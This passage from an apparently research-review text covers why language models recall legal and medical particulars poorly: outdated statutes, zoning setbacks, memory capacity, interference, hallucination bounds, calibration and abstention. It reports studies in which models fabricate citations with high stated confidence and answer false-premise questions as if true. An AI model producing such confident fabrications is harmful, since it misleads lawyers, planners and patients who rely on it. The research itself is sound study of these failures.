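If the change came well before a model's training cutoff, missing text can't be the whole explanation. Vladika and colleagues searched the Cochrane reviews, which pool the studies on a medical question and are often updated, and found 512 questions whose verdict had changed. For example, a 2011 review found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, and the 2019 update found that they may, though the benefit may be small. All eight models tested had 2023 cutoffs, and the great majority of the latest verdicts were older than that.

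The models gave the outdated verdict for 32 to 41 percent of the questions, but a model that picked at random would do so a third of the time, because every question had the same three options (supported, refuted or not enough information). Six of the eight models agreed slightly better with the old verdicts than with the new ones, and the other two agreed better with the new. The models' explanations are stronger evidence of outdated knowledge than these scores. Vladika and colleagues read many of the explanations and found that outdated references were the most common reason for a wrong verdict, with models often citing studies many years old.

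*LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides a more exact test, using Chinese statutes. It gave models the name of a statute and a date, and asked which version was in force. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 61 percent, though it could give the effective date of a named version 88 percent of the time. It could evidently recall many of the dates but did not reliably use them to find the right version.

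Letting the model reason at length before answering barely changed its score on that task, because listing every version of a statute depends on memory. When the question named a version and asked only whether it was in force on a given day, the model could reason its way to the answer by comparing two dates, and reasoning at length raised Gemini's accuracy from 64 to 93 percent. Some of the failures may be errors of form, since the most common mistake was to name the right statute but omit or invent its version label.

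A model that was not trained on an amendment has to be given the new text, but if it was trained on both versions, including the date in the prompt may be enough. Asking the model about each version separately is one way to tell which of the two causes applies.

### New law for old events

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, did exactly that, and found a bias in the opposite direction. China's Civil Code took effect in 2021 and replaced several earlier statutes. Courts usually still apply the earlier law to events from before that date, so a judge in 2023 may have to decide a dispute about a 2016 guarantee under rules that no longer bind anyone else. Huang and colleagues gave nine models the facts and claims from real judgments and asked which provisions applied, and in which version. Their score is

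Score = provisions that match in article and version / provisions named by the model, the court or both

If a court relied on three articles, a model that named two correctly, gave the wrong version of the third and added an irrelevant fourth would score 2/4, or 50 percent.

When set to reason at length, all nine models scored above 70 percent when the new code applied and below 25 percent when the old law did. Between 69 and 94 percent of their errors came from applying the Civil Code to older events. Yet when Huang and colleagues showed the models a provision and asked whether it came from the code or the statute it replaced, they were right 88 to 100 percent of the time. Such high scores mean that ignorance of the old law can't explain most of the failures, even though recognizing a text is easier than recalling it and a guess between two options is right half the time.

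A short hint that the date of the events might matter raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 14 percent to nearly 50. Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from about 2 percent to 11. So the knowledge was present in at least some models, and the prompt determined whether they used it.

These results show that models do not always favor the older text. The Civil Code was a famous reform that presumably prompted an enormous amount of new writing within a few years. Chatbot users also mostly ask about the present, which makes current law a sensible default. The preference for new law may be weaker elsewhere. On German questions about past events, Prior and colleagues found a clear advantage for more recent dates only when the models searched the web, where current versions of a statute are easier to find than old ones.

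Legal work often involves earlier versions of the law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 156,650 decisions of Thai courts and found that 51 percent cite a provision that the legislature has since amended or repealed. In one such decision, from 2014, a woman had died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The court refused because the section then in force did not include siblings. Parliament added them in 2015. A model given the 2014 facts and today's text awarded the sister the money, but it decided the case correctly when given the older text.

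Giving 13 models the current text of an amended section, instead of the version in force at the relevant time, lowered their scores by an average of 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. Scores fell by 0.45 points where the rule itself had changed, but did not fall where only the wording had changed. They fell by 0.79 points where the legislature had repealed the whole section.

Most published scores for legal models don't count this kind of error. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. Of these, 44 cite statutes in their answer keys, but none grades whether a model used the right version. The keys also go out of date. In the group's earlier benchmark, which used the Thai statutes of 2024, 2.3 percent of the citations were obsolete two years later. One was for the minimum age for marriage, which Thailand changed in 2025, so a model would score lower for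 giving the current age than the old one.

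## Why particulars are recalled worse than principles

Researchers have offered several reasons why a language model might explain building setbacks well and still misstate a particular one. Few training documents mention any one local rule, and models recall rarely mentioned facts badly. A model can piece a forgotten principle together from related knowledge but can't do that with a number. Many local rules also look nearly alike, so a model can mix them up. Training also teaches the model to guess when it can't recall a fact. Most of the evidence comes from trivia questions and invented facts, and it is much stronger for some of these reasons than for others.

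### How often a local rule appears in training text

Many documents mention "Portland" and many mention "five feet", but a model can learn Portland's side setback only from documents that connect the two. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. When fewer than five documents mentioned both, the number that mentioned only one no longer predicted whether a model knew the answer.

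Outsiders cannot make the same count for the leading commercial models because their developers do not publish the training text, but indirect evidence suggests that many local facts are rare in it. Kalai and Vempala note that public meeting notes may contain unremarkable facts that nobody mentions anywhere else. A decision to let one owner build a foot closer to the alley would be such a fact. Developers also try to remove duplicate pages before training, which can reduce several copies of an ordinance to one. Peskoff and colleagues found few local ordinances in the machine-readable collections that researchers use.

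But cities want people to find their rules. Portland publishes its setbacks in the code and in a web summary, and architects and real estate agents presumably repeat them. Kalai and Vempala similarly point out that even an uncited academic paper usually appears on its author's CV, on a university page and in several indexes. The main setback in a large city may appear in hundreds of documents, while an exception in the same chapter may appear in only one or two. The first step of the argument, that local rules are rare, is therefore probably right for small towns and for exceptions, but doubtful for the best-known figures in large cities' codes.

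### What repetition does for recall

Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant training documents. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of trivia questions correctly when around 10 training documents mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer, and more than 55 percent when 10,000 did. These counts are rough, because in a sample of 300 documents the method had picked out, only a third contained enough information to answer the question.

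Questions about rare facts do not seem to be harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues found that people who could read the source text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data. They also trained a smaller model twice, once on the full text and once without the documents relevant to a sample of questions, which made up about 30 percent of all documents. Removing them sharply reduced accuracy on questions that had many relevant documents, but hardly changed it on questions that had few, because the model had already failed most of those. The experiment is good evidence that repetition itself improves recall.

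In 2022, making models larger seemed to help surprisingly little with rare facts. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen and colleagues, 2022) used 14,000 questions and measured each subject's popularity by Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15 percent, one with 20 billion scored 16 percent, and GPT-3 scored 19 percent. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts.

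That estimate now looks far too pessimistic. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 201 models on questions at seven levels of obscurity, such as the year in which a little-known museum opened. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.6 percent overall and 67.4 percent at the second most obscure level. Li roughly estimates that it stores as much factual knowledge as an open model with 4.7 trillion parameters would, with a plausible range from 1.5 to 15 trillion, the top of which is still under 2 percent of a quadrillion.

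Recall still drops as facts become more obscure. At the most obscure level, the best models scored between 22 and 28 percent, partly through lucky guesses. Across 93 open models, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 points to the overall score. Some of that pattern comes from the way Li built the test. Li sorted the questions by trying them on six models, most of them in order of size, and dropped those that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong, which favors large models. Refusals also count as failures, so a cautious model's score may understate how much it can recall.

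### Whether there is room for the rules

A model might forget local rules because it runs out of space. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much a model can store by training small models from scratch on biographies of invented people. They measured knowledge in bits. If a value is equally likely to be any of D possibilities, storing it takes

log₂ D bits

so a setback that could equally well be any of 16 distances takes 4 bits. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter. When each appeared 100 times, they stored about 1.

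These figures allow a rough calculation for local codes. Peskoff and colleagues collected the codes of 9,239 cities and counties. Suppose, with invented figures, that each code has 1,000 numerical requirements and that each requirement takes 4 bits:

9,239 × 1,000 × 4 ≈ 37 million bits

At 1 bit per parameter, storing these facts would take 37 million parameters, about half a percent of a 7-billion-parameter model. Storing the names of the places and rules would take more, but space alone doesn't seem to be the obstacle.

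Models need more parameters to store facts when their training text includes irrelevant material. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, seven-eighths of the training text was junk, and the models' capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. At that capacity, the local codes would need about 740 million parameters, a tenth of the same model. For facts that appeared 1,000 times, capacity fell by a factor of only 1.3. When the researchers put a special marker in front of the useful text, much as a web address identifies a source, the reduction at 100 appearances shrank from a factor of 20 to 2. A model might therefore learn a city's code better if its developer kept the official page's web address with the text.

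A rule that appears three times in the training text falls well outside the range these experiments tested. The biographies also contain no outdated or mistaken copies of a fact, unlike the web. Still, the results suggest that low exposure is a bigger problem for local rules than the amount of information they contain.

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) draws a different conclusion from the limits on a model's memory. It treats recall as telling facts apart from a much larger number of plausible falsehoods. If the facts are sparse and follow no pattern, a model without enough memory for an exact list will tend to accept many of the falsehoods too. On this account, a model could have seen Portland's setback often and still accept "six feet." The 37 million bits take up little memory by themselves, but local rules must share limited memory with everything else a model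 learns.

### Facts that a model has stored but can't recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* challenges the idea that models never learned the rare facts they get wrong. To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it a Wikipedia article up to just before the fact and had it continue the text or answer a question about what came next. They then asked about the fact without the article, in two phrasings and both directions. A model counted as knowing the fact only if it answered all four versions correctly most of the time.

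Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 percent of the facts from the most popular fifth of the articles and 94.5 percent of those from the least popular fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it could directly recall 84.6 percent of those from the most popular fifth but only 63.3 percent of those from the least popular. Most of the difference between familiar and obscure facts therefore arose in recall rather than storage. When the strongest models reasoned before answering, they recovered between 40 and 65 percent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

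Longer reasoning or a better question may help a model recall a setback requirement it has stored, but only a document will help if the model has not stored it. Huang and colleagues' results on China's Civil Code fit the first case, since the models usually recognized the old provisions they had failed to apply.

But even the least popular Wikipedia article is a poor proxy for a town's zoning code, because developers value Wikipedia as training text and other websites copy it widely. In Li's test, which includes much more obscure facts, reasoning added 2.3 points on average across 30 pairs of models. The gains were largest for moderately obscure facts and vanished for the most obscure ones. Both explanations may therefore be right about different rules. A model may have stored Oregon's deadline for injury claims but sometimes fail to recall it, and may never have learned North Bend's rear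 setback.

### Why a principle survives a patchy memory

A model that has retained nothing from Portland's list of reasons for requiring setbacks can still reconstruct most of it from the general knowledge that fire spreads between buildings, that firefighters need room for ladders and that people dislike being overlooked. But it can't work out from this whether the side setback is five feet or six.

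Li draws a similar line between skills, which better training methods can pack into fewer parameters, and facts, which a model has to store one by one. A founding year shows how little a model can save on a fact. General knowledge might narrow the year to a range of about 500, but the exact year still takes

log₂ 500 ≈ 9 bits

The model size needed to reach a given score on ordinary tests of ability halves about every three and a half months. If factual recall followed the same trend, scores on Li's test would rise by about 1.3 points a month among models of equal size. Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found a rise of 0.13 points a month, too small to distinguish from zero. So newer training methods have improved reasoning much more than they have improved the storage of facts.

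Extending this to professional principles is an inference, because Li did not ask about them, but it seems reasonable, at least for principles that follow from common knowledge. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* provides some complementary support. When the strongest models had not stored a fact, reasoning rarely produced the right answer, succeeding for at most about a fifth of such facts.

Models can sometimes guess numbers correctly, however. Mallen and colleagues found that models could answer some kinds of question without knowing the fact, for example by inferring a person's nationality from their name or by answering "red" whenever a question asked for a color. A model that answered "five feet" to every question about side setbacks would be right in Portland and North Bend but wrong in McMinnville, where the answer is six feet. It would score well on a test of typical cities and make its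 errors in places with unusual rules.

Principles also appear in far more documents than particulars do, so the effect of reasoning is hard to isolate. The American voting age of 18 is as arbitrary as any setback distance, but models recall it because so many documents repeat it. The gene comparison by Pericharla and colleagues has the same weakness, since the symbols were also far more common than the catalog numbers. A better test would compare a famous number with an obscure principle.

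### Rules that look alike

Portland, North Bend and McMinnville each have a residential zone called R5 or R-5, with front, side and rear setbacks. Thousands of other zoning codes use similar words with different numbers. A model trained on many of them might attach one city's number to another city's name.

The clearest experiment on this kind of interference is in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers taught a small model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, that invented places were in particular countries. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random labels such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The researchers then tested the model on real cities that it had known before.

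After a million new facts about places with realistic names, accuracy on the real cities had fallen by 39 points from its peak. After a million facts about random labels, it had fallen by no more than 4. The amount of damage also depended on how closely the new names resembled real ones. The researchers made two intermediate sets by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with random characters, and measured how similar the model's internal representations of the new names were to those of real cities:

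| Type of invented name (10,000 facts each) | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random label | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of memory, in which learning a new fact also changes the model's answers about similar subjects:

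Push on the old answer = strength of the update × similarity between the two subjects

If the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the update also shifts its answer for Milan toward Greece, because it represents the two names similarly. One update rarely changes an answer, but the effect accumulates over many similar facts and is most likely to change answers in which the model had little confidence. Consistent with this account, the model's internal representations of the real cities drifted about twice as far when the new names were realistic as when they were random.

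The researchers taught the new facts in a separate stage after pretraining, whereas pretraining mixes old and new facts and gives the model many chances to correct itself. The model also learned every new fact, even when there were a million with similar names, so the similarity damaged older knowledge without preventing new learning. In a related experiment, penalizing the model for drifting from its earlier predictions reduced the damage from about 15 points to 2. The experiment also doesn't show whether section numbers interfere with one another, because its random labels looked nothing like the names of real cities, whereas section 12.110 looks a lot like section 12.115.

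Academic citations are more like provisions, because many of them share the same words. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when several papers had similar titles and authors, a model could combine them into one plausible citation. This happened even with highly cited papers, so repetition doesn't fully prevent a model from confusing similar facts.

A model can also recall a well-known fact in place of a similar but less familiar one. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports that such errors rise linearly with the logarithm of how much more popular the better-known fact is. Going from ten times as popular to a hundred times would therefore add as many errors as going from a hundred to a thousand. The errors also increased with model size, which is surprising because larger models generally have much better recall.

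If interference explains mistakes about zoning, the wrong answers should often be correct for somewhere else. A model asked about McMinnville's 20-foot rear setback would tend to give Portland's five feet or North Bend's ten. Researchers would have to allow for chance matches, because five and ten feet are common setbacks everywhere. Curran and colleagues found hallucinations for Sydney, but the lawyers did not check whether the same rules existed in other places, so those results do not show whether interference was the cause.

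### Why the model answers anyway

A model that can't recall a setback gives one anyway, partly because tests that give no credit for "I don't know" encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for that answer. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its scoring guide an admission of ignorance might still score below a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

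This incentive applies to both principles and particulars, so it can explain why models make false statements when recall fails, but not why recall fails more often for particulars. Developers can also train against it, as the gap between Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon suggests.

In 2025, Anthropic reported finding what looks like part of the mechanism inside Claude. The model has a circuit for declining to answer that is active by default. When the model recognizes a person or thing, a "known entities" feature switches the circuit off. (A feature is a pattern of activity inside the network that corresponds to an idea.) Anthropic's researchers suspect that many hallucinations occur when the circuit switches off by mistake.

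*Do I Know This Entity?* describes similar features for athletes, films and other subjects. The researchers found them with sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's activity into simpler patterns. Strengthening or weakening these features could make a model refuse to answer questions about subjects it knew, or invent details about subjects it did not know. The researchers had trained the autoencoders on a model that had only been pretrained, but the same features also controlled refusals in the chat version. Later training therefore seems to have repurposed an existing mechanism.

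Such a mechanism could cause errors about local rules. The name "Portland" would presumably activate a known-entity feature in any large model, even if the model had not learned the setback requirement it was asked about. If so, a model might guess more readily about an obscure rule in a famous city than about the same rule in a town that rarely appeared in its training data. The experiments with athletes and films did not test this.

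### A lower bound on guessing

Kalai and colleagues also worked out how often a model should be wrong about facts that follow no pattern. They started by turning the task of writing a true answer into the easier task of judging whether an answer is valid. For a given question, let V be the set of valid answers, including "I don't know", and E the set of plausible wrong ones. Imagine a quiz in which half the items are valid answers from the training text and the other half are wrong answers picked at random. A language model can take this quiz if the researchers treat an answer as "judged valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of wrong answers. They proved that

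Error rate ≥ 2 × (share of quiz items misjudged) − |V| / |E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model writes a wrong answer. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration by comparing how often the model writes the answers it rates above the threshold with how often those answers occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if δ were large, the model could reduce its penalty of −log p by raising or lowering all of those probabilities together. So a well-calibrated model that can't distinguish right setbacks from wrong ones in the quiz will also write wrong ones.

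For arbitrary facts, the result depends on how many appear exactly once in the training text. The mathematician Alan Turing discovered why such facts are informative. If many items in a sample have turned up only once, there are probably many more that have not turned up at all. Suppose that a training text contains 1,000 statements of arbitrary local provisions, and that 200 of them give a provision that no other statement mentions. The singleton rate is

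200 / 1,000 = 20%

By Turing's estimate, about 20 percent of further statements of this kind would concern provisions missing from the training text. A calibrated model that kept producing statements like these would have to make up the details of the missing provisions, and would nearly always get them wrong. The theory therefore suggests an error rate of about 20 percent. It doesn't predict that the model will be wrong about the 200 provisions themselves, which it has seen once.

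The full version of the bound subtracts several corrections:

Error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

Here N is the number of training statements and |E| is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any of the questions. The bound holds with a probability of at least 99 percent. For N = 1,000, the third term is

(35 + 6 × 6.9) / 31.6 ≈ 2.4

or 240 percentage points, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a set this small. It becomes useful for much larger ones. The next table keeps the singleton rate at 20 percent and assumes 100 plausible wrong answers to each question and perfect calibration:

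| Training statements | Correction for sample size (points) | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 242 | none |
| 1 million | 11.8 | at least 6% |
| 10 million | 4.2 | at least 14% |
| 1 billion | 0.5 | at least 17% |

Kalai and colleagues also proved that some calibrated model can keep its error rate close to the singleton rate, so the bound can't be much higher than that rate.

The singleton rate is the number of provisions that appear only once, divided by the total number of statements rather than the number of different provisions. If the training text covered 1,000 provisions, with 200 appearing once and the other 800 appearing five times each, it would contain 4,200 statements. The singleton rate would be 200 / 4,200, or about 5 percent.

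Kalai and Vempala's earlier bound is similar but less useful for short numerical answers. One of its corrections is 300 times the number of facts divided by the number of possible falsehoods. With 100 wrong distances for each correct one, that correction alone is 300 percentage points. The bound works better for longer statements, such as full citations, where possible falsehoods far outnumber facts.

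### What the bound assumes and what it allows

The bound applies to an idealized world in which the training text contains no errors, each fact has one correct answer and one way of being written, and users ask questions in the same proportions as the training text covers them. Kalai and Vempala also assume that facts never change, but zoning codes change. Errors in the training text would probably make a real model worse than the bound suggests.

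The assumption that the facts are arbitrary, so that none helps to predict another, may have the opposite effect. Neighboring cities copy each other's codes, front setbacks are usually deeper than side ones, and round numbers are common. A model can learn these patterns and guess better than chance. *Innovation* (2026) shows how much Kalai and Vempala's bound depends on such assumptions. One version assumes only that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. It guarantees nothing once the number of training documents exceeds roughly the number of unseen statements divided by the number of facts. Adding an assumption about how often each fact is likely to appear removes that limit.

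Experiments support the general relationship but not a precise formula. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) treated the bound as an equation and found that its coefficients varied considerably with the model's type and size and with the data. The 20 percent in the example above is therefore an illustration, not a forecast for any real model.

Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucinations about facts that appear more than once in the training data, so errors about an often quoted California statute would need another explanation, such as interference or a failure of recall.

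A system can also avoid these errors entirely. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and answers "I don't know" to everything else. Its probabilities don't match those of ordinary text, so δ is large and the bound doesn't restrict it. Later training can also make a language model less calibrated. GPT-4, for instance, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after further training. A search tool can supply the missing provisions, although a model that finds nothing may still guess if its training rewarded guessing. The theorem therefore limits models that imitate their training text closely and answer from memory, but developers can still build systems that check the code or decline to answer.

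### Which steps researchers have tested on regulations

The link between frequency and recall has the best support from professional material. Both GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 recalled common diagnosis codes much better than rare ones, but those studies measured how often hospitals use a code, not how often it appears in training text. For law, Curran and colleagues and Hariri and Ho could only compare errors with a place's population, which is an even rougher substitute for frequency in training text. Mississippi's high score in the unemployment insurance test shows how poorly population can predict a score.

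Liang and colleagues' work on Chinese building codes comes closest to testing whether models can recall principles when they can't recall numbers. The models they tested did far worse on numbers in tables than on design concepts, mainly because the models lacked the text. But the results don't show whether the models had never stored the numbers or had stored them and could not recall them. They also don't show whether the concepts were easier because the models could work them out or because more people write about them.

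The best evidence of interference between real statutes is Huang and colleagues' finding that models applied China's famous new Civil Code to disputes under the older laws it replaced. Those errors seem to show a popular rule displacing a less popular one, but they could also reflect a sensible assumption that users want current law. The experiments that measured interference directly used invented place names. The evidence on known-entity features comes from subjects such as athletes and films, and the singleton bound comes from a mathematical model.

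Researchers could test this more directly using the open model OLMo 2, whose training text is public, and the collection of local codes published by Peskoff and colleagues. They could count how many documents in the training text state each city's setback distances, then ask OLMo 2 for the distances and the reasons behind them. If rarity in the training text is the main cause of poor recall, accuracy on the distances should rise with the count, while accuracy on the reasons should stay about the same from city to city. Researchers could also check whether the wrong distances match those in neighboring towns' codes.

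## Saying "I don't know" and rejecting a false premise

A model that can't recall many facts would still be fairly safe to consult if it said so whenever it lacked one, since the user could then look up the answer. Current models do this inconsistently, and they often state a wrong citation as confidently as a right one. When a question assumes something false, such as that a repealed article is still in force or that an invented blood test exists, they often answer as if it were true.

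### How a model can know more and mislead more

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers with 80 percent confidence, about 80 of them are correct. A model abstains when it says "I don't know", but the grading instructions of *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test built around unanswerable questions, also count expressing high uncertainty or pointing out a problem in the question.

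In an invented example, a planner asks two models for the side setback in ten towns. The first gets seven right and gives 95 percent confidence for all ten. The second gets six right. It gives 90 percent confidence for five answers, all correct, and 20 percent for the other five, one of which is correct. The planner looks up every answer with confidence below 50 percent.

| | First model | Second model |
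|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 7 | 6 |
| Answers the planner looks up | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong setbacks left on the drawings | 3 | 0 |
| Expected calibration error | 25 points | 5 points |

The first model knows more, but it puts three wrong distances on the drawings. To calculate the error in the last row, researchers group the answers by confidence and add up, over all groups,

(answers in the group / all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

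The first model has one group, with a gap of 95 − 70 = 25 points. The second has two equal-sized groups, with gaps of 10 and 0 points, so its error is 5 points.

A model needs a low calibration error, but its confidence also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If the first model had stated 70 percent confidence every time, its calibration error would be zero, and the planner still couldn't tell which three answers to look up.

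Real models can also be more knowledgeable without being better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 leading models 200 multiple-choice questions, some with unknowable answers, and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several reasonably accurate models had worse confidence scores than a baseline that guesses at random and reports calibrated confidence in its guesses. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models, like people, are overconfident on average.

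### Three ways to measure confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model to give a numerical confidence along with its answer. A second method uses the probabilities the model computes for the tokens in its answer, such as the 0.6 for "five" in the earlier setback example. The third is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model chooses the words of its answer. If the model answers "five feet" in eight of ten attempts, its confidence in that answer is 80 percent.

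All three measures of a model's confidence can mislead. A model generates a stated confidence number the same way it generates other text, so the number may not match how often the model is right. Token probabilities depend on wording, so a model that strongly favors one answer may still split its probability between "five" and "5". Many users also can't see these probabilities. Generating repeated answers takes more computation, and a model can make the same mistake in all of them. Still, agreement among answers did give some information about errors in Curran and colleagues' test of everyday legal problems.

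Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, compared 27 versions of these methods on 583 medical cases. They revealed each case in stages, from a single sentence or exchange to the full record, and asked for a diagnosis at each stage. Confidence should rise as evidence accumulates and the diagnoses improve. In their illustration of what goes wrong, a chatbot is 98 percent confident of appendicitis after hearing about stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever. It then switches to a urinary tract infection, with 95 percent confidence, when told that the patient also has diarrhea.

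No method was reliably best. Some ways of asking for a number did better than the alternatives on synthetic cases and real doctor-patient dialogues, but clearly worse on cases from licensing examinations. Ren and colleagues got better results by retrieving a description of the suspected disease and having the model check which of its symptoms the patient had reported, denied or not mentioned. Comparisons outside medicine also conflict. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), the method that looks best can change with how researchers measure it, even when the answers stay the same.

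Stated confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in a legal test. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) asked three freely available models which articles of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law govern various matters. The models stated an average confidence of 91 percent in the citations they fabricated, and at least 80 percent in nine out of ten fabrications. Confidence averaged 95 percent for correct responses and 84 percent for incorrect ones. Alrajeh concludes that no confidence cutoff could remove the fabrications without also rejecting most of the correct answers.

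### When the right answer is missing

A lawyer looking for a precedent may find only cases that nearly fit. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, recreated this situation with 5,314 passages from American court opinions. Each passage cites a case, but the description of the case's holding (what the court decided) is hidden, and the model has to choose the right holding from a list of five. For 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the right holding in the list with a similar one from another case. A sixth option was that none of the holdings applied.

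| Model | Picks a holding when none is right (%) | Abstains when one is right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6 | 2.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1 | 2.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8 | 4.2 |
| Jev 1.14 | 30.1 | 26.2 |

TypeSafe's Jev is a decision model, which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. It made the fewest wrong picks but also turned down a quarter of the items that had a right answer. Returning probabilities does not by itself make a model this cautious, since OpenAI's decision model picked a wrong holding 61 percent of the time.

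The text-writing models in this test were mostly small and cheap, and Demir ran them with little or no reasoning, so the leading models may do better. However, Demir notes that *AbstentionBench* found, across twenty datasets, that training models to reason can make them worse at abstaining.

In a pilot with 1,000 items, Demir also asked GPT-6 Luna for its confidence. Its stated confidence averaged 91 percent on its wrong picks, the same figure as for the fabricated citations in Alrajeh's test, and its calibration error was 29 points. Yet discarding every answer below 90 percent confidence removed a substantial share of the wrong picks. Stated confidence can therefore be useful even when it is much too high, but finding the right cutoff requires testing the model on a set of questions with known answers, which few law offices have.

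A second model can help when no cutoff is known. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if another decision model, pplx-decider, chose the same option, wrong citations fell from 18.4 to 9.4 percent of all items, and the share of correct answers hardly changed. But a person would have to review another 10 percent of the items even though the right holding was on the list.

The problem also occurs in medicine. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026) compares models on 8,742 questions from 15 medical datasets. Most of the models had trouble both noticing that the correct answer was missing and using an option to abstain.

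### Repealed articles and imaginary dissents

A direct answer to a question with a false premise is bound to mislead. When Dahl and colleagues asked 2023 models about imaginary dissents, the models often accepted them as real. Alrajeh's more recent test includes a similar problem, with questions that no article answers. One asks about Article 32 of the Saudi law, an article that a later decree repealed. Others ask which article of that law sets a deadline, such as the 72-hour limit for reporting a data breach, when the deadline is in the implementing regulations. The instructions always allowed the models to answer that no such article exists.

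The models gave that answer, or said that they were unsure, for 89 percent of the trap questions about the GDPR but only 50 percent of those about the Saudi law. They named an article in six of nine responses about deadlines from the regulations, and they invented content for the repealed article in two of four responses about it. These counts are small because Alrajeh reached the limits on free use after collecting 372 of 720 planned responses.

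The gap between the two laws matches a gap in the models' recall. When asked ordinary questions about which article governs a matter, they were right at least 94 percent of the time for the GDPR and at most 40 percent for the Saudi law. A model has to know a law well enough to rule out every article before it can say that none sets a certain deadline. So a model may be worst at noticing a false premise where its recall is worst, and a user can't count on abstention to make up for poor recall. Asking in Arabic instead of English made no consistent difference.

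Alrajeh also asked yes-or-no questions that paired a real article with the wrong subject. The models accepted the false pairing in 19 percent of responses and rejected it in 64 percent. Some of these rejections may reflect a tendency to answer no, since the models confirmed only 58 percent of the true pairings.

Refusing to answer doesn't correct a false premise. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage, when in fact she joined the majority. A reply that the model can't discuss an opinion without a citation contains nothing false about the case, but the user still believes she dissented.

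### Invented diseases and tests

In medicine, a false premise can come from a typing error, a misheard word or an old note that someone copied forward. To test how models handle such errors, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MHB*, built the Medical Hallucination Benchmark from realistic medical conversations and published case reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted 14 types of trap in 4,695 cases, and 60 licensed physicians checked them. One case report describes a man with blood in his urine, and the question asks for the "CRHI" of his tumor, an index that does not exist. In a conversation, the trap can be in the assistant's own earlier message. For example, the assistant tells a patient with severe chest pain and sweating that it may just be stress, and the patient then asks for the best way to rest. The next reply should tell the patient to get emergency care.

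Each case has about four criteria, and the hallucination rate is the percentage of criteria that a model fails:

| Model | Conversations | Case reports | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16.5 | 34.6 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.7 | 32.3 | 33.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.4 | 36.0 | 38.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.7 | 53.3 | about 48 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.3 | about 48 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 51.3 | 62.4 | 59.0 |

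(Lu and colleagues do not state the two rounded figures in their text. They follow from the others, which imply that case reports make up about 70 percent of the combined rate.)

Claude's rate of 29.1 percent is the average share of criteria that its replies failed, not the share of replies that contained a hallucination. A reply that fails one criterion out of three adds only a third of a failure, so the share of replies with some failure could be higher. But some criteria penalize omissions. The case with the invented index also requires a discussion of kidney function, so a model could reject the index and still lose that point. Gemini wrote the traps and DeepSeek-R1 graded the replies, though both were also among the models tested. Invented tests, drugs, guidelines and papers were among the most effective traps in the conversations.

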